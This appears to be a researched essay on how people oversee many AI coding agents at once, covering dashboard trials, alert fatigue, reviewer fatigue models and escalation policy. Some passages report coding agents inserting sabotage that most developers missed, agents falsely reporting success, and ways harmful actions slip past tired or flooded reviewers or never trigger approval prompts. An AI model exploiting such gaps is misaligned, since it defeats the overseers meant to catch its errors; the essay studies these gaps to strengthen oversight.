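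To find out which agent needed them, developers clicked from window to window or watched for an agent's busy icon to stop spinning. Sometimes they discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer. For long jobs, some checked the files the agent had produced or statistics from its log. These show more than the icon, which spins the same way whether the agent is fixing the right file or the wrong one.

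Some developers also relied on summaries. One found long logs "overwhelming" and asked the agents for short summaries instead. Seven kept text files of each session's decisions and outcomes, and one who read many such files said, "I'm not looking at code". Summaries let overseers follow several agents at once, but when an agent writes the summary, the overseer is judging the agent's work by the agent's own description of it.

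### Four signals

Developers most often stepped in when an agent finished, took longer than expected, hit an error or asked for clarification. A finished agent was ready for another task. A delay might be a deployment still running after ten minutes instead of the expected two or three. Errors and requests for clarification were the urgent signals that developers most consistently missed. Overseers attend to a question once they see it, but it may be in a window that nobody has opened.

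These are developers' own accounts, half of them from research interns, and nobody counted the missed signals. But people have little reason to falsely claim that they overlook their agents' questions, and 11 of the 16 developers who later took part in the trial also said they missed changes in their agents' status.

The interviews partly support the earlier prediction that overloaded overseers will develop private rules. The developers arranged their screens very differently but gave similar accounts of what made them step in. This isn't a real test of the prediction, because they weren't working through a shared queue under the same instructions.

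Each of the four signals is either an event or the absence of an event that was due. An agent working steadily on the wrong problem produces none of them until it signals completion.

### The dashboard trial

Long and colleagues built a tool called ParallelPilot, which had three parts. A planning screen showed which tasks depended on each other or would change the same file. A logger recorded and summarised each session. A dashboard showed a card for each agent, and the card blinked when the agent asked a question, hit an error or went quiet for too long. When an agent reported that it had finished, its card turned green and prompted the developer to check the result.

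Each of the 16 developers spent 20 minutes on each of two small projects, a dating app and a shopping app. They used ParallelPilot for one and ordinary coding tools for the other. Half used ParallelPilot first, so practice couldn't easily explain the difference. Each project had six tickets, which are short written descriptions of a change to make.

With ParallelPilot, developers completed 0.445 tickets a minute instead of 0.272, which is the 63% gain mentioned earlier. Fourteen developers finished all six tickets with it, compared with eight without it. At their busiest, developers ran an average of 3.25 agents with it and 2.31 without it. They also rated their ability to notice when an agent had finished or needed them at 6.19 out of 7 with it, compared with 3.63 without it.

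However, their rating for being in control rose only from 3.94 to 4.31, and their rating for successfully redirecting an agent only from 3.94 to 4.13. Neither change was significant. A trial of only 16 people could have missed a modest improvement, but any improvement was much smaller than the one in noticing.

The trial tested the whole package, so it can't show which part helped. Developers who reported the largest gains in planning and coordination tended to have the largest gains in completed tickets. Those who reported the largest gains in monitoring felt more efficient, but Long and colleagues found no significant link between those gains and how much they completed. This is weak evidence from a small group, but it suggests that much of the extra output came from preventing agents from interfering with each other's work.

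### Keeping up with agents is not checking them

An overseer can keep up with agents using a status card that shows which are running, which have stopped and which need an answer. To check whether the work is right, the overseer needs to look at the code, the data or other evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's report. When Long and colleagues asked which setup made it easier to verify an agent's output, nine of the 16 developers saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose their ordinary tools.

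Better tracking may make checking harder. Two developers said switching between windows in their usual setup had refreshed their memory of what each agent was doing. With the dashboard they didn't need to switch as often, and another developer described "giving up my internal representation" of the work. One noticed "a tendency to just keep going forward" and to inspect less deeply. These are a few people's impressions, but they could plausibly explain why a large gain in awareness brought little gain in control.

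The trial couldn't measure whether anyone caught fewer errors, because it didn't require developers to review the code. Long and colleagues cite another study, *Coding with "Enemy"* (2026), in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code. The study attributed 67% of the failures to minimal code review and 22% to a plausible cover story. Deliberate sabotage is harder to spot than an accidental error, so these figures don't give the miss rate for ordinary work. They do show that a person can work alongside an agent without noticing a serious problem in its output.

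The same gap exists in military testing. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 testing practices and warned that an operator's presence doesn't by itself amount to human oversight. It didn't assess whether people can supervise agentic systems, partly because doing so would require studies of human operators.

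### Reminders that doctors have dismissed before

Hospitals and clinics have much longer experience with software that alerts its users. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York. Over three and a half years, these clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and diabetes tests. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders they received.

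Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, and the likelihood of accepting a given reminder was 30% lower for each additional one. Suppose a clinician who gets three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. If a fourth reminder cuts the rate to 14%, the clinician accepts 0.56 per visit, slightly fewer than before. This assumes that the extra reminders caused the drop, which an observational study can't establish.

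Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Clinicians dismissed 87.9% of repeats when they had dismissed the first reminder, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted it. Some of these repeat dismissals are sensible, since a patient who refused a vaccine in March may well refuse it again in June. But a hasty first answer can also determine how the clinician responds to later reminders.

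Two other results don't fit the usual idea of fatigue. Clinicians with more patients or visits in a year were no less likely to accept reminders, which counts somewhat against the earlier prediction that more work leads to weaker checks. But this test was crude, because yearly totals don't show how rushed each visit was. Clinicians also didn't generally respond less to a new reminder over the months, although Ancker and colleagues could follow only six new reminders for long enough to tell.

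Timing also affects how people respond to an alert. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), staff reported quickly dismissing alerts that popped up when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. Two inferences about overseers are that someone who opens a window to answer an agent's question may pass over a warning about something else, and that an agent's repeated warnings will usually get the same answer as the first.

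### When problems are rare

People who search for something rare often miss it. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues were the first to measure how target frequency affects visual search. People missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the trials, and 30% when they appeared in only 1% of trials.

People could miss rare targets more often because the targets become harder to see, or because people demand more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to test both explanations. They found a large shift towards answering "nothing there" and no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from other objects. Professional radiologists and security officers showed about the same shift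 as novices. The small studies reported the largest effects, which may mean that studies with weak results went unpublished, so the true effect is probably somewhat smaller.

Researchers disagree about the cause. One account is that people learn from experience that "nothing there" is nearly always right. This fits Caruso and colleagues' finding that the shift was larger when people got feedback on their accuracy after every trial. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) notes that in some circumstances the effect comes from a motor habit, in which people get used to responding "absent" and do it too soon.

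A newer explanation is boredom. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a coloured letter T among Ls. The T appeared in half of the trials for some people and in one in ten for others. The researchers occasionally asked them whether they had been thinking about the task. People missed a larger share of the targets when they were rare, even though nobody told them when they were wrong. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of this effect.

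The effect may not carry over to people who oversee agents. Overseers rarely learn right away that they have missed something, and in two of the more realistic tasks that Caruso and colleagues discuss, spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells, the effect appeared only with feedback. Most of these experiments also used pictures or shapes, whereas overseers read and reason. Finally, users often find agents' visible mistakes, so the rare target is a harmful mistake that looks like normal work.

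*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) may be closer to an overseer's situation, because its participants looked for several kinds of target at once. They found the common kinds more quickly and more often than the rare ones. This suggests that an overseer who constantly deals with questions, errors and finished tasks will be better at spotting those than at spotting a false report of success.

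### Right answers without the right reasons

Security analysts face a similar problem to overseers, because software raises far more alarms than they can investigate. At the security centre described in *SherAgent* (2026), hundreds of high-priority alerts a day still need a person after automatic filtering, and each takes 10 to 20 minutes to investigate. Even 200 alerts at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours, or more than six eight-hour shifts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large centre where only about one alert in 10,000 was linked to a real attack.

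In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts six cases from their own security centre and 30 minutes to work through them. For each case, they had to decide whether the alarm was real and explain why. The analysts decided correctly 83% of the time, but decided correctly and gave a valid explanation only 31% of the time.

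One case involved harmless activity by software developers. Eleven of the 12 analysts classified it correctly, but only one could explain what had set off the alarm. Some confirmed that it had simply felt normal. The analysts often complained of missing information, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the company's equipment database. One analyst finished in 18 minutes, very confident, without ever opening the detailed fields.

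Moosmann and colleagues infer that analysts relied on intuition, experience and rules of thumb. That seems likely, although a hurried analyst might have a good reason and write it down badly. Relying on what feels normal also works well when most alarms are false. Four of the six cases were false alarms, so dismissing every case would have scored 67%. The analysts missed a real threat in five of 24 chances, which is better than dismissing everything but still a lot of misses for professionals on a familiar system.

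An experiment with mostly inexperienced participants gives a more hopeful result. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 51 people judged 50 simulated alarms each. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% for the other. The group with more false alarms didn't miss significantly more attacks, but they took about 40% longer and escalated many more harmless alarms because, as one of them explained, they didn't want a threat to go unnoticed.

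This suggests that people can stay careful when most alarms are false, provided they have time to spare. All the participants finished within the hour, and one in seven of their alarms was an attack, a far higher rate than a real analyst sees. In earlier research summarised in the same paper, people who couldn't confirm whether an alarm was accurate tended to obey all alarms or ignore them all. An overseer who sees only a raw command may be in that position.

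### What gets attention and what doesn't

These studies suggest that people who triage informally prioritize what is easy to see and easy to finish. None tracked which of several agents an overseer opened and then measured what the overseer missed, so the table separates what researchers observed from inferences about people who oversee agents.

| State of the agent | Likely attention | Observed | Inferred |
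|---|---|---|---|
| In the main window | More | Developers followed a primary task closely and missed updates elsewhere | The main task won't always be the one that could do most harm |
| Asking, failing or late | More, once someone notices | These signals made developers step in, but they often missed questions and errors | Repeated warnings will get the same answer as the first |
| Just finished | A quick look | Completion told developers that an agent was ready for more work | Overseers will often assign the next task before checking the last one |
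| Needs only a short answer | More | No direct measurement | Overseers will clear small requests before starting a long check |
| Busy and quiet | Less | Steady activity wasn't among the four signals | The overseer will open this window last |
| Drifting away from the task | Less | No direct measurement | No single moment will look wrong enough to prompt a check |
| Wrong, but reporting success | Less | Most developers in one study missed planted sabotage | Many honest but false reports will get through too |

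The claim that overseers prefer questions they can answer quickly has the least support. It rests mainly on a comparison with creaming, in which caseworkers favour clients who seem likely to succeed quickly. Answering an agent's question takes a minute and visibly gets the agent moving again, while an hour spent checking a finished task may show only that it was fine.

Quiet agents resemble the inactive cases in a lawyer's caseload, except that they continue to act while nobody is watching. If an agent drifts slowly from its task, the change is especially hard to catch, because each step may look reasonable to someone who compares it only with the step before. To notice the drift, the overseer has to remember what the agent was originally told to do.

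Not every overseer works this way. One engineering manager in the interviews treated agents like junior staff and checked whether each one was making progress and approaching its task sensibly. Overseers can choose to check quiet agents, but nothing on the screen reminds them to.

A dashboard with alerts for questions, errors and delays should help overseers notice the signals they most often miss, but it could also make the imbalance worse. If responding to alerts fills the overseers' available time, agents without alerts will get even less attention than before. This too is an inference, and an experiment could test it by planting mistakes in the work of agents that show no sign of trouble.

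### Eight agents and ten minutes

Suppose an overseer has ten minutes between meetings, and eight agents were working during the first one. The details are invented, including the time each agent needs.

| Agent's task | What the screen shows | What has happened | Minutes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login page | Finished, all tests pass | The work is correct | 3 |
| Customer records | Finished, all records moved | 300 of 12,000 records are missing | 4 |
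| Search | A red error message | A file is missing | 2 |
| Email templates | A question about wording | The agent needs a one-line answer | 1 |
| Deployment | Still running, seven minutes late | The process is stuck | 2 |
| Payments | A turning spinner | The agent is rewriting code that it should leave alone | 4 |
| Monthly report | A stopped spinner in a covered window | The agent is waiting for permission | 1 |
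| Help pages | A turning spinner | The work is going well | 3 |

The overseer has time for only half of the 20 minutes it would take to check all eight agents properly. The interviews support the idea that questions, errors, delays and finished tasks will draw attention, but the order and length of the visits below are inferences.

The overseer answers the question about wording, then fixes the error and restarts the deployment, which takes five minutes. They then spend two minutes on each of the two finished agents, reading the summary, seeing nothing wrong and writing a new instruction. In the last minute, the overseer clicks quickly through the remaining windows, finds the stopped spinner and approves the request.

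The overseer has not found either of the serious problems, but has good reason to feel that the ten minutes went well because all eight agents are now working. The payments agent is still changing the wrong code, and the agent that lost 300 customer records has started a new task that may depend on them.

In the same ten minutes, the overseer could have checked the customer records and the payments code, answered the question and dealt with the permission request. The search and deployment agents would then have sat idle until after the meeting. Everyone would have noticed that delay, but it might take weeks for anyone to notice the missing records.

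The overseer couldn't have known which agents had gone wrong. Four of them showed no sign of trouble, and checking all four would have taken 14 minutes. But the overseer could tell from the start that a mistake with payments or customer records could do more damage than one on a help page. By choosing agents according to possible harm, the overseer would have found both problems, though only because the example puts them in the two most sensitive tasks. If a mistake had been on a help page, the overseer would have missed it either way.

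## Can sending more decisions to a human make a system less safe?

In the example of the eight agents, the overseer did best by choosing what to check according to possible harm. Often software makes that choice instead, letting some actions through and escalating others to a person for a decision. A cautious designer may want a high escalation rate, because every extra action a person sees looks like another chance to catch a mistake.

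Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that sending more decisions to a human can make a system less safe. Suppose one coding agent escalates five actions a day and another escalates 500. The overseer reads all five carefully. With 500, the overseer may use up their attention approving hundreds of harmless actions, and then approve a dangerous one too. Reid and colleagues call this oversight saturation and warn that it can begin long before any particular failure gets through.

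The load formula doesn't capture this problem because it includes only time. At 45 seconds each, 400 reviews take five hours, which fits in a working day. Turan's model adds a limit on how many reviews a person can do well.

### A reviewer who tires

The model gives the reviewer's reliability as

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the load, or the number of actions the reviewer has handled so far, and r(ℓ) is the reviewer's reliability, or the chance that they stop a dangerous action at that load. C is the capacity, the number of reviews a person can do before reliability starts to fall. The slope is the reliability lost with each review beyond C, and r_min is the lowest value reliability can reach.

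Turan sets the slope at 0.02 and the floor at 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 then catches every danger in the first 25 reviews, but has a 50% chance of catching one at the 50th review and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

Turan simulated the review of 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, and a language model scored the rest. The software escalated every action that scored above a threshold, so lowering the threshold raised the escalation rate. A dangerous action could get through if the software didn't escalate it or if a tired reviewer approved it.

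| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangers let through at that rate | Dangers let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These results come from a formula whose fatigue curve Turan assumed, and Turan says a study of real reviewers would have to replace that curve. The percentages also don't show what would happen in ordinary work, because two thirds of the actions were dangerous.

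Even within the simulation, the gap depends partly on the order of the actions. With everything escalated and a capacity of 25, the formula implies that the simulated reviewer would let through about 52% of the dangerous actions if they were evenly spread. The reported figure is 57%, which suggests that more of them came late, when the reviewer was already tired.

Turan also tested whether reviewers agree about what is risky, but used a language model to play three personas, a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict, compliance-minded one. The pragmatic persona called 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. Overall agreement among the personas was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Human reviewers might agree more or less than this. The personas' majority view matched Turan's own labels 74% of the time, so a different person's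 labels could have changed which actions the simulation counted as dangers.

Someone who wants a harmful action approved could also overload a reviewer on purpose.

### Four dangers in 400 actions

A simpler example shows where the effect comes from. Suppose an agent takes 400 actions a day, including four dangerous ones spread evenly through the day. The overseer has a capacity of 50, with the same slope and floor as before.

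If the overseer reviews everything, the first 50 reviews are perfect. Reliability falls over the next 40, averaging 59%, and stays at 20% for the remaining 310. The average is

(50 × 1 + 40 × 0.59 + 310 × 0.2) ÷ 400 = 33.9%

so the overseer catches about 1.4 of the four dangers. If software instead picks out the 50 riskiest actions and these contain 80% of the dangers, the overseer reviews them all while fresh and catches 3.2.

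The next table shows the intermediate steps, assuming that the remaining 20% of dangers are spread evenly across the other 350 actions and that the overseer sees the chosen actions in the order they arise.

| Actions reviewed | Dangers among them | Average reliability | Dangers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.6 | 100% | 1.6 |
| 50 | 3.2 | 100% | 3.2 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 76% | 2.5 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 48% | 1.7 |
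| 400 | 4.0 | 34% | 1.4 |

Going from 50 reviews to 100 adds an average of 0.1 dangerous actions to those the overseer sees, but reduces the overseer's reliability by a quarter. Too few reviews are also bad, because an overseer who looks at only 25 actions misses more than half the dangers despite being fully alert.

A little direct evidence supports targeting. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison in which the share of hidden misbehaviour caught was about 15% higher with targeted escalation than when people checked everything, with false alarms held at 1%. This is only one comparison at one setting, but its result is in the same direction as the model's.

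### What would break the result

Targeted review is better than reviewing everything only if the ranking is good enough. In the example, the 50 chosen actions must contain more than 34% of the dangers. Fifty actions picked at random would contain 12.5%, and the overseer would catch only half a danger a day. The ranking therefore has to be nearly three times as good as chance.

In this model, more review is always better if the ranking is useless. Each extra review has at least a 20% chance of stopping a danger if there is one, so total useful attention never falls. More review reduces safety only when the software could have identified the extra actions as probably harmless but escalated them anyway. Real people may do worse than the model. In the reminder data from Ancker and colleagues, an extra reminder could leave clinicians accepting slightly fewer reminders in total.

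It isn't clear how good the rankings are. Turan's software stopped missing dangerous actions only when it also escalated nearly every safe one, but it was tested on a list of actions chosen to be difficult. The automatic reviewer in Anthropic's experiment stopped most of the planted commands, but those were clearly dangerous.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by simulating approval policies. The policies' safety ranking changed with the assumed strength of fatigue, and reducing the number of prompts helped only if the important ones remained. In two attack scenarios, the harmful action succeeded under every form of approval tested because it never triggered an approval prompt.

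The order of review matters as much as the number. If the overseer could sort the whole day's actions and start with the riskiest, reviewing all 400 would catch about 3.4 dangers, slightly more than stopping after 50. The overseer's fatigue would do no harm at the end because nothing important would be left to review. An overseer can sort finished work this way, but not permission prompts, because they arrive one at a time while an agent waits.

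The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer catches every danger, which Turan accepts is optimistic. Reviewing only the top 50 is better than reviewing everything only if a fresh reviewer is much better than a tired one. If a fresh reviewer catches 40% of dangers and a tired one catches 20%, reviewing everything catches 0.9 dangers and reviewing the top 50 catches 1.3. In that case, the top 50 must contain at least 57% of the dangers for targeting to catch more. If the reviewer catches 20% whether fresh or tired, reviewing everything catches 0.8 dangers and reviewing the top 50 catches 0.64.

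Rest can also reverse the result. If the overseer recovered fully during each break, which is an optimistic assumption, four sessions of 100 reviews would catch 3.0 of the four dangers, and eight sessions of 50 would catch all four.

### Do people tire like this?

Anthropic's testers had a catch rate of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which supports the direction of the curve. These figures don't support its starting point, because the assumed reviewer begins at 100%. They are also little help in determining its shape, because two averages fit both a flat stretch followed by a straight decline and a steady decline from the first prompt. The figures compare different testers, so they don't show how any one tester's catch rate changed.

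The benefit of targeting depends on the ratio between fresh and tired reliability, and the measured ratio is surprisingly close to the assumed one. Suppose an overseer catches 17% of dangers in the first 50 reviews of the day and 5% in the other 350. Reviewing everything catches an average of 0.26 of the day's four dangers. Reviewing only the top 50 catches 0.54, and it does better than reviewing everything as long as those 50 contain more than 38% of the dangers, compared with 34% in Turan's version. Targeting therefore still helps, but the benefit shrinks to about one extra danger caught every three or four days. Either way, at least three of the four dangers get through on an average day.

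Radiologists' detection rates fall much more slowly with fatigue. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, use an older study of people reading mammograms, in which the rate of correct detection fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. If the reviewer of the 400 actions declined steadily to 66% in the same way and then stayed there, reviewing everything would catch 2.7 dangers, compared with 2.4 for targeting. If the decline continued at the same pace all day, reviewing everything would catch 2.2, and targeting would still catch 2.4.

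Whether more escalation makes a system less safe therefore depends on how far reliability drops after the first hundred or so reviews. Nobody has published data on that drop for people who approve agents' actions. Reading a mammogram is also a radiologist's whole task, while a permission prompt interrupts other work, which is a reason to expect overseers' reliability to be closer to the testers' figures than to the radiologists'.

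### Software that allows for a tired expert

Turan's model adapts research on learning to defer, in which software learns both to make a decision itself and to recognise when a human expert would probably do better. Most of the early work treated the expert as equally reliable all day.

Zhang and colleagues' system, FALCON, drops that assumption. It counts the cases it has sent to the person. As the count rises, the simulated expert's performance improves, peaks and then declines along an S-shaped curve. FALCON learns by trial and error to use a limited number of human decisions where they help most. It may send a hard case to a fresh expert but decide an equally hard one itself an hour later.

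Across four sets of images, FALCON beat the methods that assumed the expert's performance stayed constant. On one standard set, its accuracy, averaged over all ways of splitting the work, was 74.0, against 71.0 for the best rival. Its lead was about four points when the expert tired quickly and just over two when the expert hardly tired. With an expert who hardly tired, sharing the work was barely better than giving it all to the expert or all to the model. All the experts were simulated, and they never recovered within a session. The mammogram test also used simulated experts, applying the radiologists' decline to images of colon tissue.

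*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes software that learns how an expert's accuracy usually changes over a session, instead of assuming the shape of the curve in advance. It also adjusts when the expert's recent answers turn out right or wrong. One test used the real answers of three people who had labelled small photographs. Accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points higher than with software that ignored time, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from knowing the usual pattern. In the main simulation, hiding all feedback about the expert's answers lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

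Mou and colleagues also simulated a radiologist's working week, based on a study in which performance declined during each day, partly recovered after a midday break and recovered less towards the end of the week. Software that tracked this pattern did better than software that didn't, though they had exaggerated the changes in performance to make the methods easier to tell apart. They warn that once software stops consulting a tired expert, it gets no new answers from that person and so can't detect that the expert has recovered.

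A simpler approach is to cap each person's caseload. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system that assigns suspected bank fraud cases to a team of analysts. It estimates how likely each analyst is to judge each case correctly, then finds the assignment with the lowest expected cost that keeps everyone within their quota. DeCCaF doesn't account for analysts getting tired, so only the quota protects them from overload.

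With nine simulated analysts and one classifier, DeCCaF reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average. In one of six scenarios, it did no better than handing out cases at random. The software there couldn't predict which decisions the analysts would get right, which is the bad-ranking problem again. (It had the same difficulty in another scenario and still beat random assignment, perhaps because it could at least tell which cases to leave to the classifier.)

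These systems are less directly useful for agents than they seem. When FALCON spares a tired expert, a classifier of known accuracy decides the case, whereas an agent's action that isn't escalated may simply run. The feedback that Mou and colleagues use is also harder to get for agents. A photograph has a known label, but an approved command that did hidden damage looks like a correct decision until someone finds the damage.

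### Queues and abandoned prompts

Extra escalations can do harm through delay as well as fatigue. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, treats escalations as a queue and assumes that requests arrive at random and review times vary widely. Under those assumptions, if a single overseer averages 45 seconds per review and is busy 70% of the time, a request waits a little under two minutes on average. If the overseer is busy 95% of the time, the average wait is about 14 minutes. Agents that stop while they wait would send fewer requests and shorten the queue, but waits would still rise steeply as the overseer approached full load.

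An overseer's answer is useless if it arrives after the action can no longer be undone. *SARC* therefore compares the expected wait with the time in which someone could still reverse the action, and denies the action if no overseer can answer within that time. This means a designer needs to know how many people will be available to answer before choosing what to escalate.

*Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) also models the congestion that escalation causes, but assumes that the humans are always right. It acknowledges that the model leaves out fatigue, which might make people less accurate as well as slower as the backlog grows. If the model included both congestion and fatigue, the best policy would presumably be to escalate even less.

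People can also turn the prompts off, which Zhong and colleagues blame on prompts that are too frequent and uninformative. Turan's reviewer never does this and, however tired, still looks at every action and stops a fifth of the dangerous ones. If a designer raises the escalation rate from 50% to 100%, some users may turn the prompts off, which cuts their rate to zero and means they stop no dangerous actions.

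### Checkpoints or general review?

So far the question has been how many single actions to check. An overseer could also stop checking single actions and use the time to follow the work as a whole. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, model this choice for a researcher who supervises AI agents on a social science project. The researcher has one unit of effort for each stage of the project. A share λ goes to a checkpoint for that stage, where the researcher must approve the work before it continues, and the rest goes to general review of the project. The best share is

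λ* = (1 ÷ ψ_A) × ln(χ × n × ψ_A ÷ ψ_Z)

where ψ_A is how productive effort is at the checkpoint and ψ_Z how productive it is in general review. The agent produces n candidate outputs for the stage, and χ measures how tightly their quality clusters. The model assumes that more candidates, and more similar ones, are harder to fit into the rest of the project, and that a checkpoint reduces this difficulty with diminishing returns.

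Suppose ψ_A = 4, ψ_Z = 2 and χ = 2. The researcher should then spend 62% of the effort at the checkpoint if there are three candidates, and 35% if there is one. If general review becomes four times as productive (ψ_Z = 8), the best share with one candidate drops to zero, so the stage should have no checkpoint. This happens whenever χ × n × ψ_A is no greater than ψ_Z.

The model doesn't include fatigue, so it supports limiting checkpoints for a different reason than Turan's. Even a tireless researcher should leave some stages unchecked if the same effort does more good elsewhere. That fits the finding that Claude Code users push back far more on plans than on single commands, if their effort achieves more on plans.

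Zhu and colleagues also ran an experiment, with expert reviewers judging the results. When agents worked without checkpoints and wrote their own code for the data and statistics, 72% of 100 runs had a critical failure. With three human checkpoints and fixed code for those steps, the figure was 16%. A smaller experiment separated the two changes, with 20 runs in each condition:

| | Human checkpoints | No checkpoints |
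|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% failed | 35% failed |
| Code written by the agent | 45% failed | 70% failed |

Checkpoints seem to help either way, though with only 20 runs per condition, chance could have affected the results a lot. The scoring also favours checkpoints, since it counted a run as a success if the researcher refused to approve it because of a flaw. That is reasonable if the aim is to keep bad research from being published, but the failure rate alone doesn't show how much good research the runs with checkpoints produced.

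The experiment doesn't test the formula, because Zhu and colleagues didn't record how long researchers spent at each checkpoint or vary how they divided their effort. A person made three decisions per project, each about something substantial, such as whether the method could answer the research question. That is very different from facing 400 prompts a day, and the results give no reason to think that 400 checkpoints would work as well as three.

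## Would more overseers, or a limit on agents per person, solve the problem?

If a reviewer can do only so many careful reviews a day, the obvious remedies are to hire more reviewers or limit how many agents each one may run. Lipsky expected these remedies to disappoint. Some evidence from hospitals suggests he was too pessimistic, but a limit that works for nurses may be easy to get around when it applies to software agents.

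### More lanes, more cars

Lipsky compared public services to the Long Island Expressway, which carries commuters into New York City. Engineers added lanes to relieve the rush-hour jams. Driving became slightly quicker, so more people drove, until the road carried more cars but the journey took as long as before.

He thought this happens in public services because people ask for more when more is on offer. When Boston opened small branches of city hall in its neighbourhoods, complaints requesting city services rose by a third. New York advertised its 911 emergency number and later had to urge people to use it less. At the end of the 1960s, by one estimate, poor Americans needed 49,000 legal services lawyers and public defenders, but perhaps 4,000 were doing the work. Doubling their number would still have left more than 80% of the need unmet.

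Even if no new clients appear, new staff may not give each client more time. For example, if the legal services lawyers actively work on only a dozen or so of their cases, a new colleague can take over some of the inactive ones. Each lawyer still works on about a dozen, so the office serves more people but gives each active case no more time than before.

Lipsky also doubted that small reductions in caseload would change how people work. An extra teacher in a school of 300 pupils might cut the average class from 30 to 27, but he wouldn't expect teachers to handle discipline very differently even with 25. Practice might improve only when caseloads fall below some threshold that a small reduction doesn't reach. He didn't test this against data, and the patent study counts against a strict version of it, since examiners' decisions changed when promotions cut their time by only 10% to 15%.

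### What two more overseers would buy

An organisation that gains reviewing capacity can use it to review better or to run more agents, and nothing about the work forces it to choose better reviews. The developers who tried Long and colleagues' dashboard ran more agents. Whole organisations may well do the same, though this is an inference.

The effect may be weaker here than the one Lipsky described, because he blamed runaway demand partly on the lack of a price, and agents cost money to run. But the person who starts an agent may not pay for the colleague's attention it uses. If they don't, that attention is a free service in Lipsky's sense.

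The numbers from the earlier load example illustrate the threshold problem. Suppose a team has 160 agents, each sending 12 requests an hour, and a proper review takes 45 seconds.

| Overseers | Agents per overseer | Seconds available per request |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 15 |
| 10 | 16 | 19 |
| 16 | 10 | 30 |
| 24 | 6.7 | 45 |

Hiring two more people adds 25% to the payroll and gives overseers four more seconds per request. That might be enough time to read a command to the end, but not to open the script it runs. Proper review requires three times the original staff, and if the organisation then triples its agents to 480, the time per request falls back to 15 seconds.

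A small experiment suggests that slightly reducing the number of agents a person oversees may not make the work feel easier. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones and asked which colour of drone had disappeared. When the number of drones fell by two from one clip to the next, people tended to rate their workload as high as or higher than when the number had stayed at the lower level. This effect disappeared after large drops. Accuracy barely changed with small steps, and the effect carried over from one short clip to the next, so the study doesn't show how an overseer would feel a month after losing four agents.

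Lipsky's argument is in one respect less discouraging for overseeing agents than for law offices. Unwatched agents keep acting, so new overseers could prevent harm just by looking at agents that would otherwise get no attention, as long as the organisation doesn't start more agents in response.

### Fewer patients per nurse

Nurses are a useful comparison because much of their work is noticing that something has gone wrong. *Hospital Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Nurse Burnout, and Job Dissatisfaction* (Aiken, Clarke and colleagues, 2002) linked a survey of about 10,000 nurses to the records of about 232,000 surgical patients in 168 Pennsylvania hospitals. Each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds that a patient would die within 30 days of admission, and with the same increase in the odds of death among patients who had developed complications. Researchers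 call deaths after complications "failure to rescue", because a nurse who spots the trouble early can often get help in time.

At 7% per additional patient, the odds of death would be about 31% higher with eight patients per nurse than with four. But the study compared different hospitals at one point in time, and those with more nurses per patient may also have had better surgeons or equipment. Aiken and colleagues adjusted for several such differences but couldn't adjust for all of them.

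A better test came from Queensland, Australia, where a law required certain public hospitals, from July 2016, to have at least one nurse for every four patients on medical and surgical wards during the day, and one for every seven at night. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality, readmissions, and length of stay* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 hospitals under the law with 28 others, before it took effect and two years later.

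The odds of death within 30 days fell by 11% in the hospitals with the new ratios. They rose by 7% in the comparison hospitals, but that change could be due to chance. Readmissions rose in the comparison hospitals and stayed level where the law applied. McHugh and colleagues estimated that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice the cost of the extra nurses.

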